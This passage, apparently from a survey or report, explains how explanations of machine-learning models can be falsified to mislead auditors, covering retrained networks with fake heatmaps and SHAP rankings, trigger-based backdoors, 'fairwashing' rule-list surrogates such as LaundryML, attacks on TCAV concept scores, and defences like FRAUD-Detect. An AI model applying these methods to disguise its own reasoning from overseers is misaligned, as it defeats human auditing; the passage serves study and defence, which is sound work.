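The 2022 appendix still appears to be part of the NAIC's review process. According to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025), the responsible task force adopted a manual for reviewing rate models in autumn 2025. An August draft of the manual (NAIC, 2025) attached the original white paper with all its adopted appendices. The draft had a checklist only for generalised linear models, the simpler kind that insurers have traditionally used, with checklists for other models to follow. It also stated that NAIC staff don't test models for disparate impact or for correlation with unlawful characteristics, and it left legal compliance to the states.

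States are testing a broader tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems. The law firm Mitchell Williams counted 11 or 12 participating states in spring 2026, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is widening the pilot.

The study of PD plots has reached the insurance profession. *Insurance: Mathematics and Economics* published it in 2025 as *Pitfalls in machine learning interpretability*, according to *Select Publications*, a list from UNSW, where Xin and Huang work. Much of the later discussion comes from the researchers themselves. When someone at a webinar asked whether any tool could identify a manipulated PD plot, Huang recommended adding ICE curves, according to the International Actuarial Association's *Questions from the Model Risk Management Webinar* (2025). In *When AI Transparency Backfires*, Huang and Hooker advise companies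 to examine the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands.

Following that advice avoids off-data points, but the result still depends on which test is used. In *When algorithms set your premium*, Huang reports that standard regulatory audit methods flagged none of 34 Illinois car insurers for proxy discrimination, the use of a neutral variable as a stand-in for a protected trait. Corrected methods flagged all 34, and 16 exceeded the threshold for substantive discrimination.

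## Neural networks retrained to give different explanations on every input

The attack on PD plots by Xin and colleagues changes a model's outputs for people who don't exist. Other researchers have retrained neural networks to change the explanations of outputs for real inputs while keeping those outputs nearly the same. They targeted local explanations, but one round of retraining can alter the explanation of almost every input, which usually changes the averages of those explanations too.

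### Two features with the same information

Suppose two features are always equal in the data, for example because a bank stores each applicant's age in two columns. The model $f = x_1$ then has many equivalents:

$$f_k = x_1 + k(x_2 - x_1)$$

The difference $x_2 - x_1$ is zero for every real person, so *k* has no effect on anyone's output. But the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1 − *k*, *k*). The table shows how the explanations change for a person with the value 3 in a population that averages 1.

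| | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Slope of the PD and ICE curves for $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| SHAP attributions | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 4 |
| Conditional SHAP attributions | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With *k* = 1, the gradient and the SHAP attribution for $x_1$ are zero for every person, so their averages are zero and the PD curve is flat. With *k* = 2, an auditor would conclude that a higher $x_1$ lowers the output. An ALE plot would have the same slopes as the PD plot, because ALE also changes $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed, and even a tiny change creates a person with two different ages. Conditional SHAP doesn't change, since each feature determines the other.

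The explanations for *k* = 1 describe the formula correctly, because the new model uses only $x_2$. They mislead only an auditor who looks at the first column and concludes that age doesn't affect decisions.

In a linear model, this trick requires features that are almost interchangeable. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ, moving a weight of $k$ from one to the other changes the outputs by an amount with standard deviation $k\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. In the French motor insurance data, age and time since licensing have a correlation of 0.92, but moving all the weight from one to the other would still change outputs by 0.4 standard deviations, which an auditor would easily notice.

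### Why the slopes are free to change

Neural networks can be nonlinear, so manipulating their explanations doesn't require exactly duplicated features. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to curved data. They assume that real inputs lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as the line $x_1 = x_2$ has one dimension in a two-dimensional plane. Training on real inputs determines the model's slopes along this surface but not its slopes in directions that point away from it.

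They proved that for any smooth classifier with bounded slopes and any target explanation, another classifier exists that gives the same output everywhere on the surface and has a gradient close to the target. If the surface has *d* dimensions and the model has *D* inputs, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most *d*/*D*. The proof rescales all slopes so that no two differ by more than 1. The new classifier matches the target exactly in the *D* − *d* directions that leave the surface, so only the other *d* directions contribute to the error.

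This bound is much stronger for images than for tabular data. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and if real images vary in only 30 directions, the error is at most about 0.01. For a credit dataset with 14 features that varies in 10 directions, the bound is 0.71, and the largest possible error is 1. The theorem shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that a developer can find it by training.

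Anders and colleagues illustrated the linear case with a bank's loan model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. It then adds the term 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes), which is zero for every applicant, to the score. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the explanations now make the bank appear to decide on financial grounds.

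However, gender's weight is still 0.9, and its PD curve is unchanged, because changing a person's gender doesn't disturb the relation between income and taxes. The attack lowers gender's rank but not its measured effect, so it would fool an auditor who reads only the ranking. To remove gender's weight altogether, the bank would need another feature that reveals gender, such as a person's title.

### The training objective

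For a real neural network, nobody can write down the altered model directly. The attacker instead continues training the original network *f* with an objective that rewards two things at once. Anders and colleagues minimised

$$\sum_i \lVert f(x_i) - \tilde f(x_i)\rVert^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_i \lVert h(\tilde f, x_i) - t\rVert^2$$

where $\tilde f$ is the retrained network, *h* is the explanation method and *t* is the target explanation. The sum on the left keeps the outputs close to the original ones, the sum on the right pulls every explanation towards the target, and γ sets the balance between them.

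The tests used three standard sets of small images, with a heatmap shaped like the number 42 as the target. The retrained networks produced heatmaps that closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical), and their accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The attack also worked on test images that the attacker had not used in training.

Other attacks replace the sum on the left with the ordinary training loss, which rewards correct predictions whether or not they match the original network's. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), treats matching the original predictions and staying accurate as separate constraints on an attacker. A retrained network can be as accurate as the original but make mistakes about different people, so checking accuracy is a weaker test than comparing individual decisions.

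### Experiments on ImageNet

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three networks for ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 categories, by adding a penalty on the explanations to the ordinary training loss. They targeted two methods that produce heatmaps, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, while Grad-CAM combines gradients and activations from a late layer into a coarser map.

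They tried three penalties to make the heatmaps uninformative. One rewarded heatmaps that highlighted the frame of the picture, another suppressed the pixels that had originally mattered most, and the third pushed the heatmap's centre of mass away from its original position. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 10,000 images not used in the retraining.

| Goal | Method attacked | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
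|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 88% | 83% | 27% |
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89% | 97% | 82% |
| Suppress the top pixels | LRP | 96% | 62% | 54% |
| Suppress the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Move the centre | LRP | 100% | 63% | 52% |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81% | 67% | 73% |

The researchers chose the thresholds for success after looking at example heatmaps, so the exact percentages are somewhat arbitrary. Across all their attacks, the share of images for which the network's first guess was correct fell by only 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

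Attacks on one explanation method sometimes affected others. When Heo and colleagues retrained ResNet50 so that LRP highlighted the frame, the attack also succeeded against Grad-CAM for 42% of images and against plain gradients for 81%. When they aimed the same attack at Grad-CAM, it succeeded against the other two methods for less than 1% of images.

Another attack tried to swap the explanations for two categories. It trained the networks on pictures containing both an African elephant and a fire engine, to make them highlight the fire engine as the reason for answering "elephant", and vice versa. On 200 new pictures, the swap worked about 95% of the time for VGG19 with LRP, but hardly ever for DenseNet121.

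A change in the heatmap could also mean that the network now uses different parts of the picture. To check this, Heo and colleagues altered pixels in order of their supposed importance and recorded how quickly the network's score fell. For a DenseNet121 retrained to fool Grad-CAM, the original heatmap was still a good guide to which pixels mattered, while the new heatmap did worse than a random order. This is good evidence that the network's reasoning had changed little and that the new explanations were false.

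### Experiments on tabular data

Heo and colleagues also retrained a network that predicts income, so that LRP no longer showed it relying on race and sex. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, studied this kind of concealment in more detail, on Adult, COMPAS, German credit data and a bank's marketing data. They trained networks with up to nine hidden layers and then retrained each one with the objective

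$$L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, *j* is the sensitive feature and α was 3. The added term penalises the network if a slight change in anyone's sensitive feature would change the loss.

The penalty uses only gradients, but gender fell in the rankings of all six explanation methods tested. The table gives results for the Adult training data, averaged over ten networks with five hidden layers. Ranks run from 0 (most important feature) to 13 (least important).

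| Method | Mean rank of gender, before | Mean rank of gender, after | People with gender in the top five, before | People with gender in the top five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 29 |
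| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0 |

Gender was not a dominant feature in these networks before the attack. No method ranked it first for more than about 106 people on average, so the table doesn't show that retraining could hide a feature that decides most cases. The SHAP figures also come from an approximation that averages gradients between people, and exact SHAP might give different results.

Dimanov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, and on test data it averaged between 2 and 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature. But the retrained networks changed the predictions for 7% of people in the bank data and 18% to 19% in COMPAS. For gender in the Adult data, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and 10.3% of predictions changed. Since there were only two possible predictions, about 6.5% must have gone from correct to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to correct. Any retraining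 would probably cause some of these changes, but an auditor who kept the original predictions would notice them.

The new explanations are also less certain to be false than those in the ImageNet experiments, because the penalty may have made the networks rely less on gender. Dimanov and colleagues argue that the networks still used the sensitive features, since these networks were more accurate than ones trained with the feature held constant. Measures of unfairness between groups rose in some cases and fell in others, which supports the paper's broader point that a low attribution is weak evidence of whether a model treats groups equally.

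### Which global explanations change

The table for Adult is direct evidence of a global effect, because a mean rank over thousands of people is a global explanation. Dimanov and colleagues also drew PD plots and found that retraining could considerably change a network's response to the sensitive feature. This is also direct evidence, but it doesn't show that the attack reliably flattens the curve.

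An attack on gradients can remove a feature from a gradient-based global ranking without changing the feature's PD plot at all. The retraining penalty acts on slopes at real people's values, and a model can have zero slope at two values of a feature and still give different outputs for them. The bank's step-shaped penalty for youth already works this way.

For images, the effect on global explanations is only implied. Heo and colleagues counted how many individual heatmaps they had changed and did not study an average heatmap. If most heatmaps highlight the frame, their average must shift towards the frame too. A perfect swap between elephants and fire engines, however, would not change an average over both explanations of each picture. The theorem by Anders and colleagues also concerns individual gradients, but it covers every point on the data surface, so an attacker who controls all of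 those gradients also largely controls their average.

### Backdoors that leave most explanations alone

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a network shows only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explainable machine learning, Noppel and Wressnegger note that people have hoped to use explanations to expose backdoors. Noppel's thesis describes backdoored networks that would disappoint this hope, because they give correct predictions and normal explanations for ordinary inputs, and a false explanation only when the input contains the trigger.

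Baniecki and Biecek make the same distinction in their notation. They define a manipulated model as one that changes the explanation of every input, while a backdoor attack also requires someone to alter the input. A backdoor therefore barely changes a global average if few of the audited inputs contain the trigger. If none do, the average and the individual explanations behind it will all look normal.

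One backdoor in their survey works in reverse: Viering and colleagues changed a network's Grad-CAM explanations and added a trigger that restores the originals. Averaging the explanations over ordinary images would then give a false result, and only someone who knew the trigger could see the true explanations.

### Defences

Anders and colleagues proposed removing the part of each gradient that points away from the data surface. In the example with two equal features, this turns (1 − *k*, *k*) into (½, ½) for every *k*, so an attacker cannot alter the explanation by changing *k*. As with conditional SHAP, however, the explanation no longer shows which of the two features the model uses. The corrected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary gradients, even when the researchers retrained networks specifically to fool them.

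The correction requires an estimate of the surface, which can take a lot of computation. For one of the small-image datasets, it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. An auditor would also need trustworthy data for the estimate, since a developer who supplied false records could distort the surface.

An option that takes less computation is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an input. Heo and colleagues could still fool it on VGG19, but the network lost about 10% of its accuracy, measured as how often the correct category was among its top five predictions. Adding random noise to the network's weights neither exposed nor undid their manipulation.

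Two defences from 2026 address related attacks. Noppel trained networks to keep their explanations stable when someone alters the input, but this doesn't help if the developer is the attacker. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests its explanation method of the same name against the detector-based attack by Slack and colleagues.

Honest developers use similar objectives, which is also a problem for defenders. Some developers penalise a network during training when its explanations differ from those of human experts, hoping to stop it from relying on irrelevant features. Noppel warns that such a penalty could accidentally falsify the explanations instead of improving the network. A bank that penalised the gradient for age in good faith would be using the same objective as Dimanov and colleagues. The bank would have to compare the scores of otherwise similar applicants of different ages to find out whether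 the model had stopped using age or only appeared to.

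## Rule summaries that misstate a model's reasons

A company can also publish a false description of how its model works without changing the model or its data. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that the party supplying the explanations may not own the model or have the authority to change it, so a false description may be its only option. The description is often a rule list, a surrogate in which the first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction.

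### Fidelity

The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it predicts what the model predicts:

$$\text{fidelity}(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[R(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

Here *R* is the rule list, *f* is the model's decision, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The measure does not depend on which features the rules use.

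Suppose ten people apply to the bank, which uses its original formula and lends to anyone who scores at least 55.

| Applicant | Age | Income (thousands) | Debt (thousands) | Credit history (years) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 36 | 13 | 1 | 45 | Reject |
| 2 | 23 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 49 | Reject |
| 3 | 21 | 28 | 6 | 1 | 51 | Reject |
| 4 | 24 | 34 | 9 | 2 | 51 | Reject |
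| 5 | 24 | 45 | 5 | 6 | 70 | Lend |
| 6 | 31 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 68 | Lend |
| 7 | 35 | 42 | 12 | 10 | 68 | Lend |
| 8 | 42 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 70 | Lend |
| 9 | 51 | 33 | 9 | 20 | 65 | Lend |
| 10 | 58 | 60 | 20 | 25 | 70 | Lend |

One rule list rejects everyone under 25, accepts the rest, and is wrong only about applicant 5. Another rejects everyone with less than three years of credit history, accepts the rest, and is wrong only about applicant 6. Both have a fidelity of 90%, but the bank's formula doesn't use credit history. Without the age penalty, all four rejected applicants would have scored at least 60 and got the loan.

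Similar pairs of rules occur in real data. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) found two such rules in a breast-cancer dataset. Of the patients covered by at least one of the rules, 98.7% were covered by both. One rule used a measure of radius where the other used measures based on area. Radius and area carry much the same information, so this disagreement is milder than the one between age and credit history.

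### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading rules can make people trust a model that they would otherwise reject. They used records with 37 features for each of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by US state courts. The model predicted which defendants would flee or commit a new crime.

The researchers recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked them which features a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

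The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. The model was itself a set of rules, so they could show it to some participants directly. One of its rules classified Black men who didn't pay rent as risky.

To describe this model, Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which produces rules on two levels. An outer condition selects a group, such as defendants charged with felonies, and inner rules describe the model's predictions for that group. MUSE takes combinations of feature values that are common in the data as candidate conditions, then searches for a set of rules that is both faithful to the model and easy to read. Their version deletes every candidate condition that mentions a prohibited feature and adds a reward for each desired feature that appears in the rules.

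In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three descriptions of it, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender included | Jail terms and missed court dates included | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
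| Description 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Description 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Description 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Differences in fidelity are too small to explain these results, and the students' written reasons also centred on race and gender. Trust rose even though the researchers warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% could be due to chance, but the difference between 10% and 88% almost certainly isn't. The earlier survey may have primed the students to look for race and gender.

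The other six students could query MUSE interactively, for example about how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Letting people ask their own questions seems to help, but six participants are too few to be sure.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when a faithful but misleading description must exist. Let *e* be the error of the best unrestricted description, and *m* the share of cases in which the best substitute model without the prohibited features disagrees with the original. Let *a* be the extra error from also keeping those features out of the description of the substitute. The best description without prohibited features then has an error of at most

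$$e + 2m + a$$

If these values are 1%, 3% and 1%, a description with at least 92% fidelity exists. Strong correlations between features keep *m* small, because the substitute can use the other features to predict the prohibited ones.

More recent experiments suggest that a company can gain trust without using false rules to hide features. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. Some participants also saw accurate but irrelevant details, such as charts of the candidate's grades. Those who saw the most details agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Conversely, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people trusted biased models less when a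 visualisation's design made the bias easier to understand.

### Rule lists that look fair

The adapted MUSE method hides particular features. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, instead searched for rule lists whose predictions look fair. They measured unfairness as the size of the demographic parity gap, here a gap in rates of favourable predictions. Their algorithm, LaundryML, looks for rule lists that minimise

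$$(1-\beta)\,\text{error} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where the error is the share of cases in which the list disagrees with the model, and *K* is the number of rules. A larger β gives more weight to looking fair, and a larger λ favours shorter lists.

LaundryML first finds the best rule list, then bans each of that list's conditions in turn and searches again. In the experiments, it repeated this until it had 50 lists for each setting. A dishonest company could then choose the most convenient one.

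The researchers imagined a group of people suing a company and demanding a single explanation for all its decisions about them. They trained random forests on the Adult data and the COMPAS recidivism data from Florida, then applied LaundryML to the models' decisions about the suing group. From the rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they selected the one with the highest fidelity.

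| | Adult (gender) | Recidivism (race) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |

The recidivism list is wrong about one decision in four, so an auditor could reasonably reject it as inaccurate, but would find the Adult list harder to reject.

A second version of LaundryML explains single decisions. It builds rule lists from only the people most similar to the person concerned, in this case a tenth of the suing group. From the lists that reach the model's decision for this person, it selects the one with the smallest parity gap. Aïvodji and colleagues applied it to 2,634 women in the Adult data and 285 Black people in the recidivism data. All had received unfavourable predictions, and the model's parity gap among the people similar to each of them was above 0.05.

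With β at 0.9, the algorithm found a suitable list for everyone, and in the Adult data every list had a parity gap of zero. But fidelity here only requires a list to agree with the model about one person. A list that rejected everyone in the neighbourhood would meet this requirement and have no parity gap, so the perfect success rate is weak evidence that these explanations would convince anyone.

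### New people and new models

Aïvodji and colleagues noticed in 2019 that fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the suing group. If the drop were large, an auditor could expose a misleading surrogate by testing it on a second sample.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) examined this on four datasets, using rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression (which predicts from a weighted sum of features) as surrogates. They fitted each surrogate to one sixth of the data and tested it on another sixth. The trade-off between fidelity and unfairness was similar on both parts, so testing on a second sample would expose only the few surrogates whose fidelity dropped sharply.

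Logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model had a fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on Marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card users. The credit-card result is less impressive because those models had unfairness gaps of at most 0.04 to begin with.

Surrogates also closely matched models they weren't built to describe. On the Adult dataset, one had a fidelity of 95% for a neural network and 93% to 95% for three other kinds of model. This is probably because models trained on the same data make mostly the same decisions. A bank could therefore update its model and keep using the same misleading description.

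The researchers suggest measuring the risk by finding the lowest and highest unfairness that any surrogate can have at a given level of fidelity. This range was wider for Adult than for COMPAS. A wide range means even a very faithful surrogate gives an auditor little information about whether the model is fair.

### What individuals are told

A rule list describes the whole model, but the bank can also send each rejected applicant the rule that applies to them. If the bank replaces the age rule with the credit-history rule, all four rejected applicants in the example receive a different reason, although no score or decision changes. Applicant 1 might wait two years to build a longer credit history, reapply at 24 with the same income and debts, and be rejected again.

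The credit-history list is wrong only about applicant 6, who got a loan, so none of the rejected applicants would notice an obvious error. A list that wrongly predicted a loan for a rejected applicant would be riskier for the bank, because it would contain no reason for that rejection. A developer choosing between equally faithful lists would therefore prefer one that is wrong only about accepted applicants.

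Explanations computed directly from the model are the same whichever list the bank publishes. With the ten applicants as reference data, SHAP attributes −7.5 points to age and zero to credit history for each rejected applicant. Gradients and ICE curves also stay the same.

Aïvodji and colleagues observed the same contrast with FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. Gender ranked second in the Adult model but last in the rule list. In the recidivism data, race ranked fifth in the model and 13th in the list. An auditor has to test the model itself, because running an explanation method on the rule list would only repeat the deception.

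A bank can also mislead an individual with a true statement. In an example from Goethals and colleagues, a bank that favours one demographic group tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income. Some software that generates such statements lets the provider choose which features to include, and if the provider excludes demographic features, the statements will never reveal discrimination.

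### Comparing fidelity between groups

In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues suggested that low fidelity for some groups might reveal misleading surrogates. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) supported part of this idea in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They proved that the difference between the surrogate's parity gap and the model's equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, where a prediction is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the error for each person is the surrogate's prediction minus the model's.

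In the ten-person example, the bank lends to all five older applicants and one of the five younger ones, a gap of 0.8. The credit-history list wrongly rejects one older applicant, which reduces the gap to 0.6. The list's average error is −0.2 for the older group and zero for the younger group, and this difference equals the reduction in the gap.

A surrogate that understates the gap must therefore have different average errors for the two groups, but its fidelity can be the same for both. If a list wrongly accepts 5% of women and wrongly rejects 5% of men, its fidelity is 95% for each group, yet it narrows a gap in men's favour by 10 percentage points. Fidelity can also differ between groups when the surrogate does not mislead. The age list in the example matches the model on 80% of the younger applicants and 100% of the older ones, and the credit-history list has these figures reversed.

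Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues developed a more precise test, FRAUD-Detect, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). For each group, the test calculates how often the surrogate accepts people the model accepted and how often it accepts people the model rejected. It flags the surrogate if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' rates exceeds a threshold. The auditor only needs to run the surrogate and see the model's decisions about the people who complained.

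The divergence grew as surrogates hid more of the model's unfairness. For decision trees imitating a random forest on COMPAS, halving the parity gap quadrupled the divergence. The researchers tested logistic regression and decision trees, but not rule lists.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the test. One COMPAS model had a parity gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate with no gap could pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 0.107. They regard this as evidence that the test is robust, but 0.107 is half the original gap, and a reduction of that size was enough for LaundryML. A lower threshold would restrict the attacker further, but the test could then also flag more of the honest surrogates.

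Some understatement is unavoidable with an imperfect surrogate. Let *T* be the share of people accepted by the model whom the surrogate also accepts, and *F* the share of people rejected by the model whom it wrongly accepts. If both rates are the same in each group, then

$$\text{surrogate's gap} = \text{model's gap} \times (T - F)$$

With *T* at 0.95 and *F* at 0.05, a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.18. With *T* at 0.75 and *F* at 0.25, fidelity is 75% and the recidivism model's gap of 0.17 shrinks to 0.085, almost as small as the 0.080 that LaundryML achieved. FRAUD-Detect would find no difference in fidelity between the groups here, so the auditor would have to object to the low overall fidelity.

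Honest explanations can also be less accurate for some groups. Balagopalan and colleagues found that fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six attribution methods, and each showed significant gender differences in quality in roughly half or more of the combinations tested. These results don't concern rule lists, but they are another reason not to treat a group difference as proof of deception. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats large differences in surrogate fidelity as a possible sign of fairwashing but notes that some are inevitable.

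Comparing predictions cannot expose a rule list that gives false reasons but matches all of the model's decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that such a list can exist when a permitted feature is a perfect proxy for a prohibited one. The list has 100% fidelity in every group and the same parity gap as the model, so FRAUD-Detect would not detect it.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested a measure of explanation quality called AXE against the detector-based attack by Slack and colleagues. AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. But that attack alters the model, so the result doesn't show that AXE could identify a false rule list for an unaltered model.

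## Concept scores and feature visualisations of image networks

Rule lists and feature rankings suit loan and bail models because features such as income and age mean something to a reader. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so people describe image networks with other methods. One measures how much a concept such as stripes matters to a class such as zebras, and another generates a picture of what one part of the network responds to. Attackers can falsify both. They can falsify a concept score without changing the network, and this also changes the concept explanations of individual images. To falsify the generated picture, they usually alter the network, but explanations of real images may not change.

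### Measuring how much a concept matters

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The auditor runs a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, and records each picture's activations in one layer, meaning the outputs of that layer's units. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept direction *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations of the striped pictures.

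For a zebra photo *x* with activations *a*(*x*), the concept derivative is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

where *h* is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a score for "zebra". A positive derivative means that making the activations slightly more stripe-like would raise the score. This is a local explanation. The TCAV score is a global one, the share of zebra photos with a positive derivative:

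$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x : S(x) > 0\}|}{n}$$

Because even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many sets of random pictures, typically 500, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The direction depends on both sets of pictures. In the simplest version, it is the average activation of the concept pictures minus the average activation of the others. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that two other common methods give the same or nearly the same direction when the sets are the same size, though one of them also needs strong regularisation. Someone who controls either set can therefore change the direction.

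### An example with five images

Suppose the layer has two units. The striped pictures have average activations of (2, 1) and the random ones (1, 1), so the concept direction is (1, 0). An attacker alters the striped pictures until their average is (0.4, 1.8), which changes the direction to (−0.6, 0.8). Replacing the random pictures with others that average (2.6, 0.2) would give the same direction. The table shows the derivatives for five zebra photos along these two directions and a third for comparison.

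| Photo | Gradient | Derivative along (1, 0) | Derivative along (−0.6, 0.8) | Derivative along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 1 | −0.44 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.8 | −0.56 | −0.1 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0.9) | −0.2 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| 5 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | −0.46 | 0.1 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average derivative | | 0.6 | −0.104 | 0.32 |

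The attack halves the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.4, but the derivative changes sign for four of the five photos. Three change from positive to negative and one from negative to positive, so the changes partly cancel in the global score. The score cannot change by more than the share of photos whose derivative changes sign. It can also stay the same while individual explanations change. Along (0, 1), for example, it is still 0.8, although photos 2 and 4 have swapped signs.

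The gradients in the second column stay the same because the network and the zebra photos are unchanged. A heatmap of which pixels mattered in photo 1 would therefore stay the same too. Only explanations that use the concept direction are affected.

### Altering the concept pictures

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) attacks TCAV by making small changes to the concept pictures. The method changes each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, over 20 steps. The untargeted version moves a picture's activations towards the average activations of 1,000 unrelated images, which makes an important concept look unimportant. The targeted version moves them towards the average for another concept.

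They tested the attack mainly on InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, using 40 pictures per concept, many of them from a public collection of textures. They also attacked a ResNet-18 that identifies bird species. They reported the average derivative instead of the share of positive derivatives. The table shows this average for stripes and zebras in four layers of InceptionV1. The last column gives the range over attacks aimed at seven layers.

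| Layer | Original pictures | Pictures with random noise | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

In most cases, the attack cut the score by about half or more, even when it targeted a different layer from the one the auditor examined. In mixed3b, however, random noise alone accounted for about half of the drop, so a low score is weak evidence of tampering. The averages all stayed positive, and they show that individual derivatives changed but not how many changed sign.

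In the targeted experiments, pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbles became important to the class "honeycomb" in every layer tested. *GCAV* (2025), a later paper on combining concept directions across layers, reports a similar attack. Altering pictures of dots raised their TCAV score for zebras in one layer from 0.52, close to the value for a meaningless concept, to 0.96. If this score is the share of zebra photos with a positive derivative, the sign must have changed for at least 44% of them. Averaged over layers, the attack raised the ordinary score by 62% and the paper's combined score by 43%, so combining layers weakened the attack without stopping it.

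The attacker needs edit access to the concept pictures and a copy of the network or a similar one. Changes that Brown and Kvinge computed for InceptionV1 also hid the importance of stripes in two networks with other architectures, at all but one of the layers they tested. Because auditors may reuse the same concept pictures for many classes and models, one altered collection could distort many audits.

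The significance test offers little protection because it draws new random pictures each time but keeps the same concept pictures, so every run has the same fault. Brown and Kvinge used 70 random sets and still found consistent effects. An auditor could also generate a picture of the concept direction to check that it looks striped, but in Brown and Kvinge's small test, pictures of attacked directions still resembled the original concept apart from odd colours.

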